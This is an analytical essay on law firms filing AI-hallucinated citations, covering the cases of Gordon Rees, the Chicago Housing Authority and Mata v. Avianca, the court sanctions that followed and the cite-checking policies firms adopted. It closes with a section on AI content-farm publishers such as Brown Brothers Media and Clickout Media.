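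Gordon Rees then searched Preston's past work. Its IT department listed about 2,700 documents she had prepared, and a partner checked the court filings among them that cited legal sources. The partner found only one other problem, in a Georgia case. The firm also assigned a partner to every case she had been handling alone.

On September 19 the firm adopted a separate cite-checking policy. Before filing, a lawyer must confirm that each cited case is still good law and that each citation is accurate and reflects what the case says, or confirm that another lawyer on the matter has checked this. The policy covers every citation, so it applies even if nobody admits to using AI. But it relies on lawyers to report truthfully that they did the checks.

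Hawkins also ordered the firm to send his opinion and both policies to every lawyer and collect an acknowledgment from each. This fills the gap in the firm's records, but it probably would not have stopped Preston, who had read the firm's handbook when she joined and told Hawkins she did not remember everything in it.

### The reported second incident

Above the Law's *Am Law 100 Firm Accused Of Filing Brief Riddled With AI Hallucinations* (February 2026) suggested that Gordon Rees had again filed a brief containing AI hallucinations. Court records support only part of this claim.

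The new accusation came from opposing lawyers in a California case, *Huynh v. Redis Labs*. Gordon Rees was trying to stop a judge from deciding the case against its client as punishment for ignoring court orders. The opposing lawyers said the firm had cited *Doppes v. Bentley Motors* for the opposite of what that case decided, since the appeals court there had ordered the same punishment. They also said some of the firm's quotations did not exist. They did not directly allege that AI had caused the errors, and no ruling on the accusation appears to be public.

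Their brief also quoted a December 3, 2025 order in *Villalovos-Gutierrez v. Pol*, a federal case. Magistrate Judge Carolyn Delaney wrote that more than one citation from Gordon Rees's side did not support the description beside it, and she warned counsel not to file AI-hallucinated citations. In the quoted passage, she does not find that AI produced the errors, and she calls a failure to check only "a potential ground for sanctions". According to the brief, the same partner had worked on both cases.

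A second judge criticized the firm's citations less than two weeks after Hawkins's opinion, but nobody has established a second AI incident. The brief that Delaney criticized may also be older than the cite-checking policy. The *Huynh* brief is almost certainly newer than the policy, and if the accusation is right, a partner ignored the policy within months of its adoption.

As Above the Law observes, lawyers were stretching the meaning of cases long before ChatGPT, and opponents now have every reason to check any citation from Gordon Rees, so the firm's errors are more likely to be caught. Similar errors by a firm without this history might have received no press coverage.

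### The firm that defended the Chicago Housing Authority

In *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority*, the agency's lawyers filed a post-trial brief citing a case that opposing counsel could not find. The firm apologized and blamed one lawyer for not verifying AI output. The judge then ordered everyone who had worked on the brief to appear and explain.

According to Klemchuk's *Sanctions for Misuse of AI in Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*, an account by another law firm, they said the drafter was a partner with eleven years of experience who had used ChatGPT to write the text. She said she knew that AI tools hallucinate but did not understand that they could invent case law. She and several colleagues had published articles about the dangers of using AI without checking its output.

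She also said she had known that other partners would review her work. They did, but the lead lawyer told the judge that he did not consider looking at the cases part of his final review. Experienced lawyers reviewed the brief, but none of them checked the invented case. Similarly, the newspapers that ran the false reading list assumed that the syndicator had edited it.

The lead lawyer argued that only one of the 58 cases cited was invented. The other side then identified fourteen places where the firm had misdescribed what a case said, including invented quotations and holdings, and found AI errors in two earlier filings. If each of the fourteen involved a different one of the 58 cases, a partner who read five cases at random would have had about a 76 percent chance of finding a problem. Checking only that five random cases existed would have had about a 9 percent chance of finding the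 invented one.

The firm had once required approval from its IT department and its leadership before anyone used AI in a brief. By the time of *Jordan*, it had dropped that rule and required only that lawyers "meticulously review" what AI gave them. When a lawyer asks for approval, a second person learns that the brief contains AI text and can arrange a check. Approval doesn't make the text accurate, and people can ignore the rule, as someone apparently did in Preston's case. Under the newer rule, only the lawyer who used AI had to know about it, and that lawyer might skip the review.

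Another court had sanctioned the same partner over a motion with at least 12 invalid citations from ChatGPT. A firm that knows about such a sanction can have someone else check that lawyer's filings, as Gordon Rees did with Preston's cases. Telling all lawyers to review carefully is a weak safeguard, and it is no stricter for those who have already been sanctioned.

On December 5, 2025, the judge ordered the firm to pay almost $50,000 and the drafter $10,000. According to Segal McCambridge's *The Perils of Blind Faith in Artificial Intelligence*, the judge was most concerned about the false statements to the court, the later misrepresentations of their extent, and the slowness to take responsibility. The firm promised to re-educate its lawyers about its AI policy, although the drafter had known enough to write about the subject.

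### Sullivan & Cromwell and Morgan & Morgan

In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most expensive law firms in the world, apologized to the federal bankruptcy court in Manhattan for a filing full of AI errors, including invented citations. Letts, a consultant, writes in the column *AI will hallucinate* that the firm already had AI policies, training and oversight, and puts its rates at $2,000 an hour or more. Low fees cannot explain the errors, since those rates would presumably have covered the cost of checking the citations.

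An incident at Morgan & Morgan, a national personal injury firm, shows a limit of approving AI tools in advance. 404 Media's *Lawyers Caught Citing AI-Hallucinated Cases Call It a 'Cautionary Tale'* reported that the firm's lawyers cited eight nonexistent cases in motions in a federal case in Wyoming, and told the judge that an AI tool had hallucinated them. The tool was the firm's own in-house platform, so an IT department that had to approve AI programs would have had no reason to reject it. Lawyers may well also trust a tool from their employer more than a public chatbot.

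According to Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, a Massachusetts judge refused in May 2026 to let T. Michael Morgan, one of the lawyers sanctioned in that case, appear in a case there. The judge wrote that Morgan had not shown he had learned from his mistakes.

### Who pays for the check

Opening a case, finding the relevant passage and deciding whether it supports the sentence that cites it might take ten minutes. At that pace, checking the 58 cases in the Chicago brief would take almost ten hours and cost about $2,900 at $300 an hour. Whether the firm or the client pays for that time depends on their fee arrangement.

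| Fee arrangement | Who pays for ten hours of checking |
|---|---|
| Hourly | The client, if it accepts the bill |
| Hourly with a cap | The client up to the cap, then the firm |
| Flat fee | The firm |
| Share of the winnings | The firm |

A cap especially discourages checking citations, because lawyers do it after writing the brief, when they are most likely to have reached the cap. Insurers, who often pay for the defense of the people they insure, commonly limit rates and research time too, which gives their lawyers a similar reason to cut the check short. But the evidence doesn't tie any of the lapses here to an insurer's rules. Preston had worked mostly in insurance defense, but she took Progressive's case as a favor to a friend and did not blame the fee.

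Hourly billing should encourage a law firm to check AI output only when its lawyers have hours to spare. In the delegation model, a worker's labor is a cost to the firm, but a law firm that bills by the hour can count time spent checking as income. A lawyer with more work than time could bill the same hours to another client, so checking brings in nothing extra. Preston told the court that she carried a heavy caseload and did not have time to learn an unfamiliar area of law. Busy lawyers at expensive firms may face the same choice, though Sullivan & Cromwell's reasons are not clear.

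The 2023 Gordon Rees policy also barred lawyers from charging clients for work that AI created. The rule is fair to clients, who shouldn't pay for hours that nobody worked. But it gave lawyers a reason to hide their AI use, since disclosing it meant giving up the fee for that work. Letting lawyers charge separately for checking AI output would reduce that incentive.

In *Dehghani v. Castro* (2025), a case in the US District Court for the District of New Mexico, a lawyer bought a brief from a freelancer through a service called LAWCLERK and filed it without reading the cases it cited, some of which did not exist. The judge quoted the service's claim that outsourcing lets lawyers "bill more hours, reduce overhead and increase profit". Lawyers gain less from outsourcing if they have to spend an afternoon checking the freelancer's work.

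### Deadlines and departures

Checking comes last, so it also suffers most when a deadline is close. Preston filed her second set of faulty papers less than ninety minutes before the hearing she needed them for. Two months later, her own lawyer filed her response to the court on the evening it was due. He explained in a footnote that she had hired him that day and that he had not had the "leisure of properly scouring the record". The response gives the wrong title number for one of the statutes, an ordinary slip that a second reading might have caught.

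There is less evidence on staff turnover. In one case before the US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, a new lawyer wrote a memorandum with false citations. The senior lawyer did not read the cited cases. She asked a lawyer at another firm to sign and file the memorandum, and he did so without reading them either. The senior lawyer then fired the new lawyer, and the judge criticized her for not treating the mistake as a lesson. Both lawyers who should have checked the citations kept their positions, and whoever replaced the new lawyer would not have learned from the mistake.

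### What lawyers told the judges

Many lawyers blame someone or something else. In *Cruz v. USA* (US District Court for the Central District of California, 2025), the lawyer who signed the brief blamed an outside lawyer who was traveling in Costa Rica and unavailable, but admitted that he had not checked the citations himself. In another California case, Kevin Little told a judge that he had used an AI tool, OpenCase, to check a draft and that false citations had appeared in a later draft, according to Law360's *Calif. Atty Apologizes, Blames OpenCase For False Citations* (2026).

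Others say they didn't know that generative AI frequently invents legal sources. One lawyer quoted in 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* told a court that this was why he had not verified the quotations by hand.

All of these people were trying to reduce a penalty, and pleading ignorance is especially useful for that. Alabama's ethics rules forbid lawyers from "knowingly" making false statements to a court, and Hawkins wrote that it is unclear whether failing to check AI output meets that standard or is only negligent or reckless. Preston broke the rule by lying about using AI, not by failing to check its output.

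Lawyers' claims that they didn't know AI hallucinates become less convincing every year. Calvert quotes a federal appeals court that in February 2026 pointed to "numerous news stories" and training courses about hallucinations. In May 2026 a judge who suspected that a wrong citation came from AI found the global firm Pinsent Masons' explanation for it "not credible", according to Canadian Lawyer's *Judge lambasts two-time artificial intelligence misuse by global firm Pinsent Masons*.

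Admissions that hurt the lawyer deserve more trust. Preston conceded that she had known about the AI use, and the lawyers in the New Mexico and *Cruz* cases admitted that they had not checked. The claim that they had no time is plausible but harder to judge, because a lawyer without the time to check a brief can ask for an extension, cite fewer cases or turn down the work. Gordon Rees also had a bankruptcy group that Preston never consulted.

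### Why the policies changed so little

A rule that each lawyer must verify AI output is as hard to enforce as a newsroom's ban on AI-written text. Someone has to test whether lawyers follow it, and at these firms that was usually nobody's job. The lead lawyer in *Jordan* thought it wasn't his job. Gordon Rees searched Preston's filings only after a judge became involved, although one partner could do the search alone.

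Lawyers agree on the standard they have to meet. Carla Wale, who directs the law library at the University of Washington, told NPR that there is no consensus on AI ethics beyond "You have to make sure it's correct" (Michigan Public, *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system*, 2026). Firms can write that into a policy in an afternoon. Deciding who will spend the ten hours checking is harder, because the time or money has to come from something else.

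Firms also benefit from having a policy even if lawyers ignore it. Hawkins listed Gordon Rees's policies among his reasons for not sanctioning the firm. In an earlier Alabama case, *Johnson v. Dunn*, lawyers at another firm violated its policy by filing material that ChatGPT had made up. The judge reprimanded the lawyers, removed them from the case and released the firm, finding that it had acted reasonably. These decisions seem fair to firms that respond honestly and quickly, but they give firms a clearer reason to write a policy than to test it.

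The $55,721.20 that Gordon Rees paid is also a weak incentive to check AI output. It comes to less than $35 for each of the firm's more than 1,600 lawyers, well below the cost of one hour of checking per lawyer. Embarrassment and extra scrutiny from opponents probably matter more.

AI policies may have prevented many errors that nobody will ever hear about, since the firms in the news are the ones where something went wrong. Fortune (2025) called such cases outliers. But Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, points out that the problem has persisted despite court orders on AI, formal ethics opinions and training courses. Nobody can say how much the policies help without knowing how many filings contain unchecked AI output at firms with and without policies.

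### What a working cite-check requires

A firm needs to name the person who will check each brief, preferably someone who did not write it. In *Jordan*, the drafter counted on the reviewers and the lead reviewer did not look at the cases, so each could say the other was part of the process. Signatures on a filing don't show who was responsible for checking it, because several lawyers may sign. In a patent case against Overstock.com, the US District Court for the District of Kansas ordered every lawyer listed in the signature blocks to explain AI-made citations that none of them had checked.

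The checker must open each case in a legal database and compare it with the brief. Calvert reports that a federal appeals court observed in February 2026 that the problem is now often false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases. The checker also has to know the field. Someone with no bankruptcy experience could have confirmed that *Columbia Gas* was a real case about trusts in bankruptcy without seeing how little it helped Progressive.

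The check must also cover the final version. If Little's account is right, software made his draft worse during the check. The legal writer Ken Crutchfield, quoted by Calvert, recommends reviewing everything at the end of drafting and editing. Any citation changed after that should go back to the checker.

The firm has to schedule time for checking citations before the writing starts. A brief with 58 citations that is due on Friday afternoon has to be finished by Thursday morning, unless the firm uses more checkers or fewer citations. The firm also needs a rule for when time runs out, such as cutting every unchecked citation.

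Finally, the check should leave evidence that someone else can test. Segal McCambridge recommends documenting the verification steps. A signed form proves little, but a list of the page and sentence supporting each citation is hard to produce without opening the cases. If a firm asked for that list for one in twenty filings, chosen at random, a lawyer who filed ten unchecked briefs a year would have about a 40 percent chance of being asked at least once for a list that didn't exist, even if none of the briefs contained an error that an opponent would notice.

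## Court sanctions for unchecked AI filings

When a law firm has no working process for checking citations, an opponent or a judge usually finds the fake case, and the court must then decide who is responsible. The history of these sanctions starts in June 2023 with *Mata v. Avianca*. Two lawyers at Levidow, Levidow & Oberman had used ChatGPT to support a passenger's injury claim against the airline, because their firm's research subscription covered little federal law. Their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist, including *Varghese*. When the airline and the judge questioned the cases, the lawyers supplied what they said were copies, which ChatGPT had also written.

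Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly and severally, so the court could collect the whole sum from any of them. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such decisions, notes that he punished them for standing by the fake cases as well as for filing them. He also ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

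### What a lawyer's signature promises

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every paper filed in a federal civil case. By signing, the lawyer certifies having made "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances" and believing that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the filing. Castel held that a fake opinion is not existing law. Richmond (2025) writes in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement* that lawyers often sign without thinking about what signing means.

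Because the inquiry only has to be reasonable, a false citation doesn't always lead to a penalty. In *Gharavi v. Google*, a January 2026 decision in Charlotin's database, a filing cited a nonexistent case that had come from Bloomberg Law, a paid research service. The judge refused to impose sanctions because the mistake was neither reckless nor in bad faith.

State courts have similar rules, which apply no matter who or what wrote the text. In the New York case *Cassata v Michael Macrina Architect, P.C.* (Kevins, 2026), a lawyer had copied whole passages from another lawyer's brief, including citations to cases that did not exist. The judge in the other lawyer's case had already criticized those citations. The lawyer who copied them denied using AI. Justice Linda Kevins doubted this but wrote that citing nonexistent cases is sanctionable either way. She quoted a bar association opinion that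 a lawyer who signs a brief does not claim to have written it, but takes responsibility for its arguments.

The duty of candor forbids lawyers from knowingly making false statements to a court. The duty matters most in these cases after someone has found the error. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, fined a lawyer $2,500 for an unchecked reply brief that AI had mostly or entirely drafted. The court fined her partly because she was not forthcoming when asked to explain.

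Two professional conduct rules, which most states have adopted in some form, cover people who did not sign the filing. Rule 5.1 requires a firm's managers to make reasonable efforts to have measures in place so that its lawyers follow the conduct rules, and requires direct supervisors to make reasonable efforts to see that the lawyers they oversee do so. Rule 5.3 sets similar duties for the work of people who aren't lawyers, such as paralegals. Bar authorities normally enforce these rules through discipline, and judges enforce Rule 11 in their own cases, but judges now also cite the conduct rules when deciding on sanctions.

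### A supervisor's fault in *Hill v. Workday*

Anthony Hill sued the software company Workday, where he had been an in-house lawyer, for discrimination. His lawyers at Webb Law Group, a California firm, filed a brief that cited nonexistent law. In September 2025 Magistrate Judge Peter Kang admonished Katherine Cervantes, one of the lawyers, for failing to ensure the citation was accurate. On April 28, 2026 he also sanctioned her supervisor, Lenden Webb, who owned the firm. The decision appears to be rare because Webb's main fault was failing to oversee someone else, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026).

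Berman's *Supervisory Duties vis-à-vis “Hallucinated” Citations* quotes Kang's reasoning at length. Kang says lawyers cannot meet their duty of candor without reading and understanding the cases they rely on. Rule 5.1 makes managers responsible for taking reasonable steps to see that the firm's lawyers meet that duty. A supervisor who remains counsel of record and never questions a defective filing has therefore failed in their own duty, even if they did not draft or sign it. Kang also considered the firm's "institutional culture" and wrote that having no policy counts against a firm.

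Webb had to pay $1,001, take four hours of training and send the order to every lawyer and paralegal at the firm. California lawyers must report most court sanctions of $1,000 or more to the state bar, which may explain the amount. Webb had told the court about the seminars he and Cervantes had attended since the error, but Kang remained concerned that Webb had not described any new procedure for checking the citations in briefs filed under his name.

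Kang wrote that "at minimum" a supervising lawyer should read every pleading and check its citations. That is stricter than the text of Rule 5.1, which asks for reasonable efforts. If supervisors had to repeat every check, a senior lawyer at the firm in the Chicago Housing Authority case would have needed about ten more hours to check its 58 citations. A more practical standard would require the supervisor to make sure that someone other than the drafter has opened each case. Kang's order does not bind other courts, so they can adopt either standard.

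### When the firm pays

Under Rule 11, a firm must share responsibility for its lawyers' violations unless there are "exceptional circumstances". Firms were therefore already liable when *Mata* was decided. Courts still disagree about whether a written policy excuses them, and two decisions from 2026 reached different results.

| | New York appeals court, June | Delaware Court of Chancery, November |
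|---|---|---|
| Lawyer's fine | $8,000 | $2,500 |
| Firm's fine | $2,500 | None |
| Firm's rule | Lawyers must personally review and confirm AI research | An experienced lawyer must review AI output |
| Lawyer's first response | Not prepared to discuss the cases | Removed quotation marks and kept the false descriptions |

The New York case began when a woman tripped on a sidewalk and sued. Her lawyer's appeal brief cited nonexistent cases and invented quotations from the state's highest court that contradicted the actual law. When the judges raised this at oral argument in May, the lawyer turned down a 15-minute recess to prepare an answer. *Attorney, law firm sanctioned for AI mistakes in court filing* (Loudon, 2026) reports that he later took "full responsibility" and admitted breaking his firm's policy, but did not address the real cases he had misdescribed. The court also fined the firm,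 even though it pointed to his clean record and threatened discipline for any future breach.

In the Delaware case, *Leiske v. Kidd*, opponents found fabricated quotations in a brief by Richard Rollo, a partner at Richards, Layton & Finger. Rollo filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the invented law. The correction also cited a real case about spending corporate money for personal benefit as support for a general claim about the motives of corporate fiduciaries, as the original brief had. Rollo complained that the opponents should have talked to him before telling the judge. Vice Chancellor Lori Will replied in her July order demanding an explanation, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.* (Will, 2026), that there is "nothing to negotiate or compromise" when a lawyer submits false citations.

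Rollo knew more than most lawyers about AI. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool that the firm had not approved for general use. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he used the tool on the brief, had a junior lawyer and a paralegal check the citations, and filed without verifying the cases himself. Will did not order Rollo to take an AI ethics course because Rollo had already completed several and led training himself.

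According to Brinsa, she spared the firm because it had a policy and had already trained over 200 people in AI ethics when Rollo filed the brief. She treated these safeguards as exceptional circumstances. That was generous, since large firms commonly have both, and the exception would excuse most of them. The firm had also put the person who broke the policy in charge of its AI work, which makes it harder to call this one employee's failure.

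The New York approach gives firms a better incentive to find out whether their lawyers follow policy, because a firm pays even when its lawyer broke the policy. But a $2,500 penalty is a small incentive, and it may seem unfair to a firm that tests its lawyers' work. Will's July order suggests a middle course. It required Rollo to describe the instructions he gave the paralegal, the databases they used and whether the paralegal's edits reached the final brief. A court could spare firms that have good answers to such questions, regardless of their policies.

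### Co-signers, opponents and clients

Courts also punish lawyers who let their names appear on a brief someone else wrote. In the Kansas patent case against Overstock.com, the lawyer who took responsibility for the ChatGPT citations was fined $5,000 and lost permission to appear in that court. Two lawyers at another firm had to pay $3,000 each, and one had to file a description of how the firm would check future filings (Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* (2026)). In the Pennsylvania case in which three lawyers relied on one another, the senior lawyer had to pay $4,000 to a legal aid nonprofit, and the lawyer who signed for her had to share his firm's new AI policy with a local lawyers' group (Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026)).

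Other judges are more lenient with local counsel, the lawyers who file papers in their home court for colleagues from elsewhere. In November 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules but fined only two. The third was local counsel who had received the brief at the last minute and accepted responsibility for it anyway (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*). That honesty deserves some credit, but local counsel can refuse to sign a brief that arrives too late to check.

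Some courts have also admonished lawyers for failing to notice and report fake citations in their opponents' filings, according to an ABA Journal article quoted by Currier (2026). Competent lawyers usually read the cases an opponent cites, so this expectation adds little work, but their clients pay for part of the checking that the other side skipped.

The heaviest sanctions for a lawyer's mistake can fall on the client. A New York federal judge imposed "case-terminating" sanctions over one lawyer's fake citations, and in October 2026 ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had exposed the citations (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). Clients cannot easily check their lawyers' citations, so ending their cases punishes people who had almost no chance of preventing the error.

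### Which filers get caught

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, started his database of hallucinations in legal filings in April 2025. It had about 160 cases by July 2025, 912 by late January 2026 and 1,455 by May 17. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that it had 2,334 by November 23, 2026.

Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material that AI made up. An opponent's accusation is usually not enough. His database leaves out fake citations that no judge wrote about, and it covers the United States best because American court records are easier to search. It includes cases in which judges inferred the use of AI. In a copy from late January 2026, Charlotin listed the AI tool as "implied" in 44 of the 50 most recent entries.

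In 28 of those 50 entries, the filer was a non-lawyer representing themselves. Rule 11 applies to these filers, but lawyers' professional duties don't, and judges usually let them off with a warning.

Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, analyzed the 114 American cases that involved lawyers as of October 2025. Of the 129 firms and offices responsible, half were lawyers working alone and another 40 percent had 2 to 25 lawyers. Fifty-six percent of the cases involved the plaintiff's side and 31 percent the defendant's. The AI tool was identified in only 34 cases, and 18 of those involved some version of ChatGPT.

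These figures don't show that lawyers in small firms are more careless. Much of the American profession works in small firms, and Pfefferkorn did not compare the figures with the number of briefs those firms file. Lawyers working alone also have no colleague to check their citations and often no budget for a research database. The two lawyers in *Mata* were not working alone, but they blamed a limited database subscription. Large firms may have made fewer errors, or had more people to catch them before filing.

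### Do sanctions deter?

Cases and penalties both rose through early 2026. The sanction in *Mata* was $5,000, while Gordon Rees paid $55,721 over its lawyer's bankruptcy filings. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports more than 225 federal cases in the first quarter of 2026, with lawyers' fees totaling over $225,000 in just four of them. Rodriguez (2026), a professor of legal writing, describes an "alarming rise" in fake citations in federal courts despite the *Mata* sanction.

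Cases could rise even if sanctions work, because more lawyers now use AI and more people look for its errors. Suppose twice as many lawyers draft with AI as a year earlier, and opponents catch a 50% larger share of the mistakes. Courts would see three times as many cases even if each lawyer checked as carefully as before. Without knowing the total number of unchecked filings, nobody can separate the effect of sanctions from these other changes.

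Repeat offenders are better evidence that sanctions sometimes fail. In April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who, after learning that he had cited a made-up case, promised not to do it again. One justice noted that he then cited "nonexistent cases at the end of the very next sentence" (Scientific American). In a New York appeal, a lawyer filed papers with 23 fake citations, many of them added after he had heard about the problem. He argued that 90 percent of his citations were accurate, and the court fined him $5,000 for the fake ones (NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*). Pfefferkorn found five lawyers with more than one case, including one with four in 30 days. But these are only a handful of people, and judges read their filings more closely after the first offense.

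Most penalties are also light. Of the 50 entries from January, 21 ended in a warning and five in an order to pay. Only two of the 21 private lawyers on the list had to pay, although a few still faced orders to explain themselves. Small penalties that few people expect to face do little to change behavior, as the model of checking showed.

The number of cases per quarter, however, fell over the first three quarters of 2026. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, according to Robert. By November 23, Charlotin had logged only 117 for the fourth quarter, though that number will probably grow as he finds more decisions. Since AI use was presumably still growing, the 19 percent fall between the first and third quarters suggests that a smaller share of AI-assisted filings now contains errors that judges notice.

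Charlotin gives most of the credit to better AI tools. The Princeton test of ChatGPT models fits poorly with this, since the newest model invented more citations than one from the year before. But the test covered only free models up to late 2025, not the research products that many lawyers use. Filings may also contain fewer fake cases and more false descriptions of real ones, which judges are less likely to catch, and some judges may have stopped writing about the problem. Sanctions may also have helped. Comparing courts that impose heavy fines with courts that mostly warn would test this better than the overall count does.

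### Certificates and Florida's rule

Some judges require a separate certification of AI use. In an April 2025 order, Will told one party to attach a sworn statement to any later filing prepared with generative AI. The statement had to name the tool, mark the passages the tool had written and confirm that a person had checked that every citation was accurate and supported the point. The law firm Ropes & Gray keeps a list of such orders. In one, a court did not punish a plaintiff but required a certificate for any future AI use, warning that "this leniency will not continue".

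In 2026 Florida changed its court rules to require verification that the legal authorities in filings "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library. Like the Gordon Rees cite-checking policy, the rule applies whether or not anyone admits to using AI. Certificates that apply only to AI text give lawyers a reason not to disclose their AI use, because those who don't disclose it have less to sign.

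The main objection is that lawyers already have these duties. A committee advising New York's courts concluded in December 2025 that the existing rules were enough, since anyone who signs a court paper certifies that it contains no false factual statements or frivolous arguments. Kevins cited that view in *Cassata*. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote in 2026 that the duty to verify citations applies "no matter the tools attorneys use", according to Calvert.

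The objection is right about the law, and Florida's wording is in one way narrower than the duty it restates. A lawyer could arguably say that a real case with the correct page number "exists" and is "accurately cited" even if it doesn't support the argument, an error Rule 11 already covers.

A specific certificate could still be useful because it shows lawyers what a reasonable inquiry involves and makes it harder to plead ignorance later. It also makes a false statement easier to prove, because the lawyer has sworn to a particular fact. But a lawyer who signs Rule 11 papers without thinking may sign a certificate the same way. Pfefferkorn suggests that every court require lawyers to declare that they understand AI is fallible, but expects some to sign and then file unchecked AI output anyway. The Kansas judge required more by ordering a firm to describe its checking procedures, including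 who does the checking.

### Errors by prosecutors and judges

Prosecutors make the same mistakes, and the stakes are higher in criminal cases. Pfefferkorn found no American prosecutors in the database in October 2025, but in January 2026 a California court ordered a prosecutor to explain a filing. A federal prosecutor whose filing contained fabricated quotations told the court that he had filed a draft by mistake, but did not mention that the errors came from an AI tool. Brinsa reports that the Justice Department's internal watchdog found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candor and referred him to the unit that considers discipline.

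In the High Court in England, a senior Crown Prosecution Service prosecutor relied on an invented case. The Guardian understood that the case came from an AI answer to an internet search. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory", according to the November report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026).

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 involving undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In one case, a police officer asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn interviews with a victim's mother into a statement that would bring "the highest sentence" and make a judge weep. The Court of Appeal condemned the method but refused to let the offender challenge a four-year sentence. The officer was taken off frontline duties. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases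 & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) counts 100 suspected and confirmed British cases of AI-invented material to date.

Judges' errors are the hardest to remedy, because a court's decision has legal force until someone changes it. Two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew decisions in July 2025 after lawyers pointed out errors in them. Senator Chuck Grassley released letters from both judges that October. Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for research against the rules of his chambers, and Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity to help with a draft. Both said the decisions had gone out without their usual review.

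An opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware quotes an appeals court's remark that everyone from junior lawyers to "judges themselves" has made AI missteps. The federal judiciary issued guidance in February 2026 that includes a section on verification, based on the existing code of conduct for judges. Rule 11 does not apply to judges, so nobody can fine them under it for an invented citation. The usual remedies are an appeal or a request for correction, and both depend on a lawyer noticing the error and being willing to tell the judge.

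Wingate told Grassley that a second clerk would now review every draft independently, and that his staff would print the cited cases and attach them to the final version. Few law firms in these cases promised a check that an outsider could inspect as easily.

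## Web and book publishers

Unlike lawyers who file invented cases and answer to a judge, publishers seldom answer to anyone before people read their work. Different kinds of publishers have different reasons not to check it. Companies that run networks of websites earn money by the page, trade book publishers make the author responsible for accuracy by contract, and scholarly publishers mostly trust their authors' reference lists.

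### Why volume pays

Web publishers earn money from advertisements each time somebody opens a page, and from casino links when a reader signs up and gambles. Neither kind of income depends much on whether the text is true, as long as search engines show the page.

Aftermath's *The Secretive Company Filling Video Game Sites With Gambling And AI* reports that one such network, run by the marketing company Clickout Media, hired a 21-year-old writer on trial for its site GamesHub in July 2025. Clickout buys websites and adds gambling content to them. It offered the writer $135 for an eight-hour shift of about six stories, or about $22.50 a story. She wrote each story, found the pictures and published it herself, with no second check. A half-hour check at the same hourly pay would have added about $8.40 a story, or more than a third.

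AI makes articles faster to produce, so checking them takes up a larger share of the total time. A person who needs five minutes to generate and post an article can publish 96 in eight hours, but only 13 if each also gets a half-hour check. A checked article would have to earn seven times as much as an unchecked one to be worth the time, and visitors who arrive from a search for a single page are unlikely to reward accuracy that well.

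Some operators don't need readable text because their sites exist to show people ads quickly. The ad-measurement firm DoubleVerify found a network of more than 200 such AI-generated sites, whose articles often appeared nonsensical, according to Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026).

### Brown Brothers Media

Three Australian brothers, Justin, Lachlan and Brendan Brown, ran Brown Brothers Media from Vietnam. The company bought publications respected in their fields, including Space Daily, VegOut and Silicon Canals, and then posted many thousands of AI-generated articles a month, according to Futurism's *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Dupré and Christian, 2026). Former insiders told Futurism that the company had fired a large share of its writers in 2024. A year later, it claimed more than 50 million page views a month. That would be more than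 NPR gets, according to A.V. Club's *How one company got caught pumping out AI "journalism"*.

Brown Brothers Media's *Our Publications*, a page on the company's website, says that named authors with subject-matter expertise write every article and that someone reviews it for factual accuracy. It also lists "25+" editors and writers. Even at 3,000 articles a month, 25 people would each have to produce or review 120, or about six every working day.

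*A Highly Trafficked Space News Site Invented a Fake NASA Engineer* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that Space Daily published articles under the name of a NASA engineer whom the company had made up. One Space Daily article from April 2026 began with the AI system's statement that it now had "all the verified sources" it needed, and nobody had read that sentence closely enough to delete it.

Justin Brown admitted to Futurism that before May 2026 the publications used bylines that "did not identify real people", some with false credentials, and said this was wrong. The company said human editors now review and approve articles and that named bylines belong to real contributors. But Tobitt notes that Futurism still found what appeared to be fully AI-generated articles, including personal essays, under bylines such as "VegOut Editorial Team".

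### Clickout Media

Clickout makes most of its money from casinos. *The SEO parasites buying, exploiting and ultimately killing online newsbrands* (Waugh, 2026) quotes a 2023 podcast in which Kristoffer Holten, a search specialist linked to the company, explained the business. Casinos pay a fixed fee for each player a site sends them, or up to 35 percent of what gamblers lose. Clickout uses the money to buy more sites. It wants established ones because Google tends to rank them highly, which also helps new casino pages on those sites. Marketers call this parasite SEO (search engine optimization).

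One former employee said Clickout had up to 300 sites. Some staff earned as little as $1,200 a month for eight articles a day, or about $7 an article. The company still replaced many of them. In February 2026 it laid off almost all the editorial staff of its gaming sites and kept a few "AI Editors", according to Insider Gaming's *The Escapist and Other Gaming Sites Pivot To AI, Hold Mass Layoffs*.

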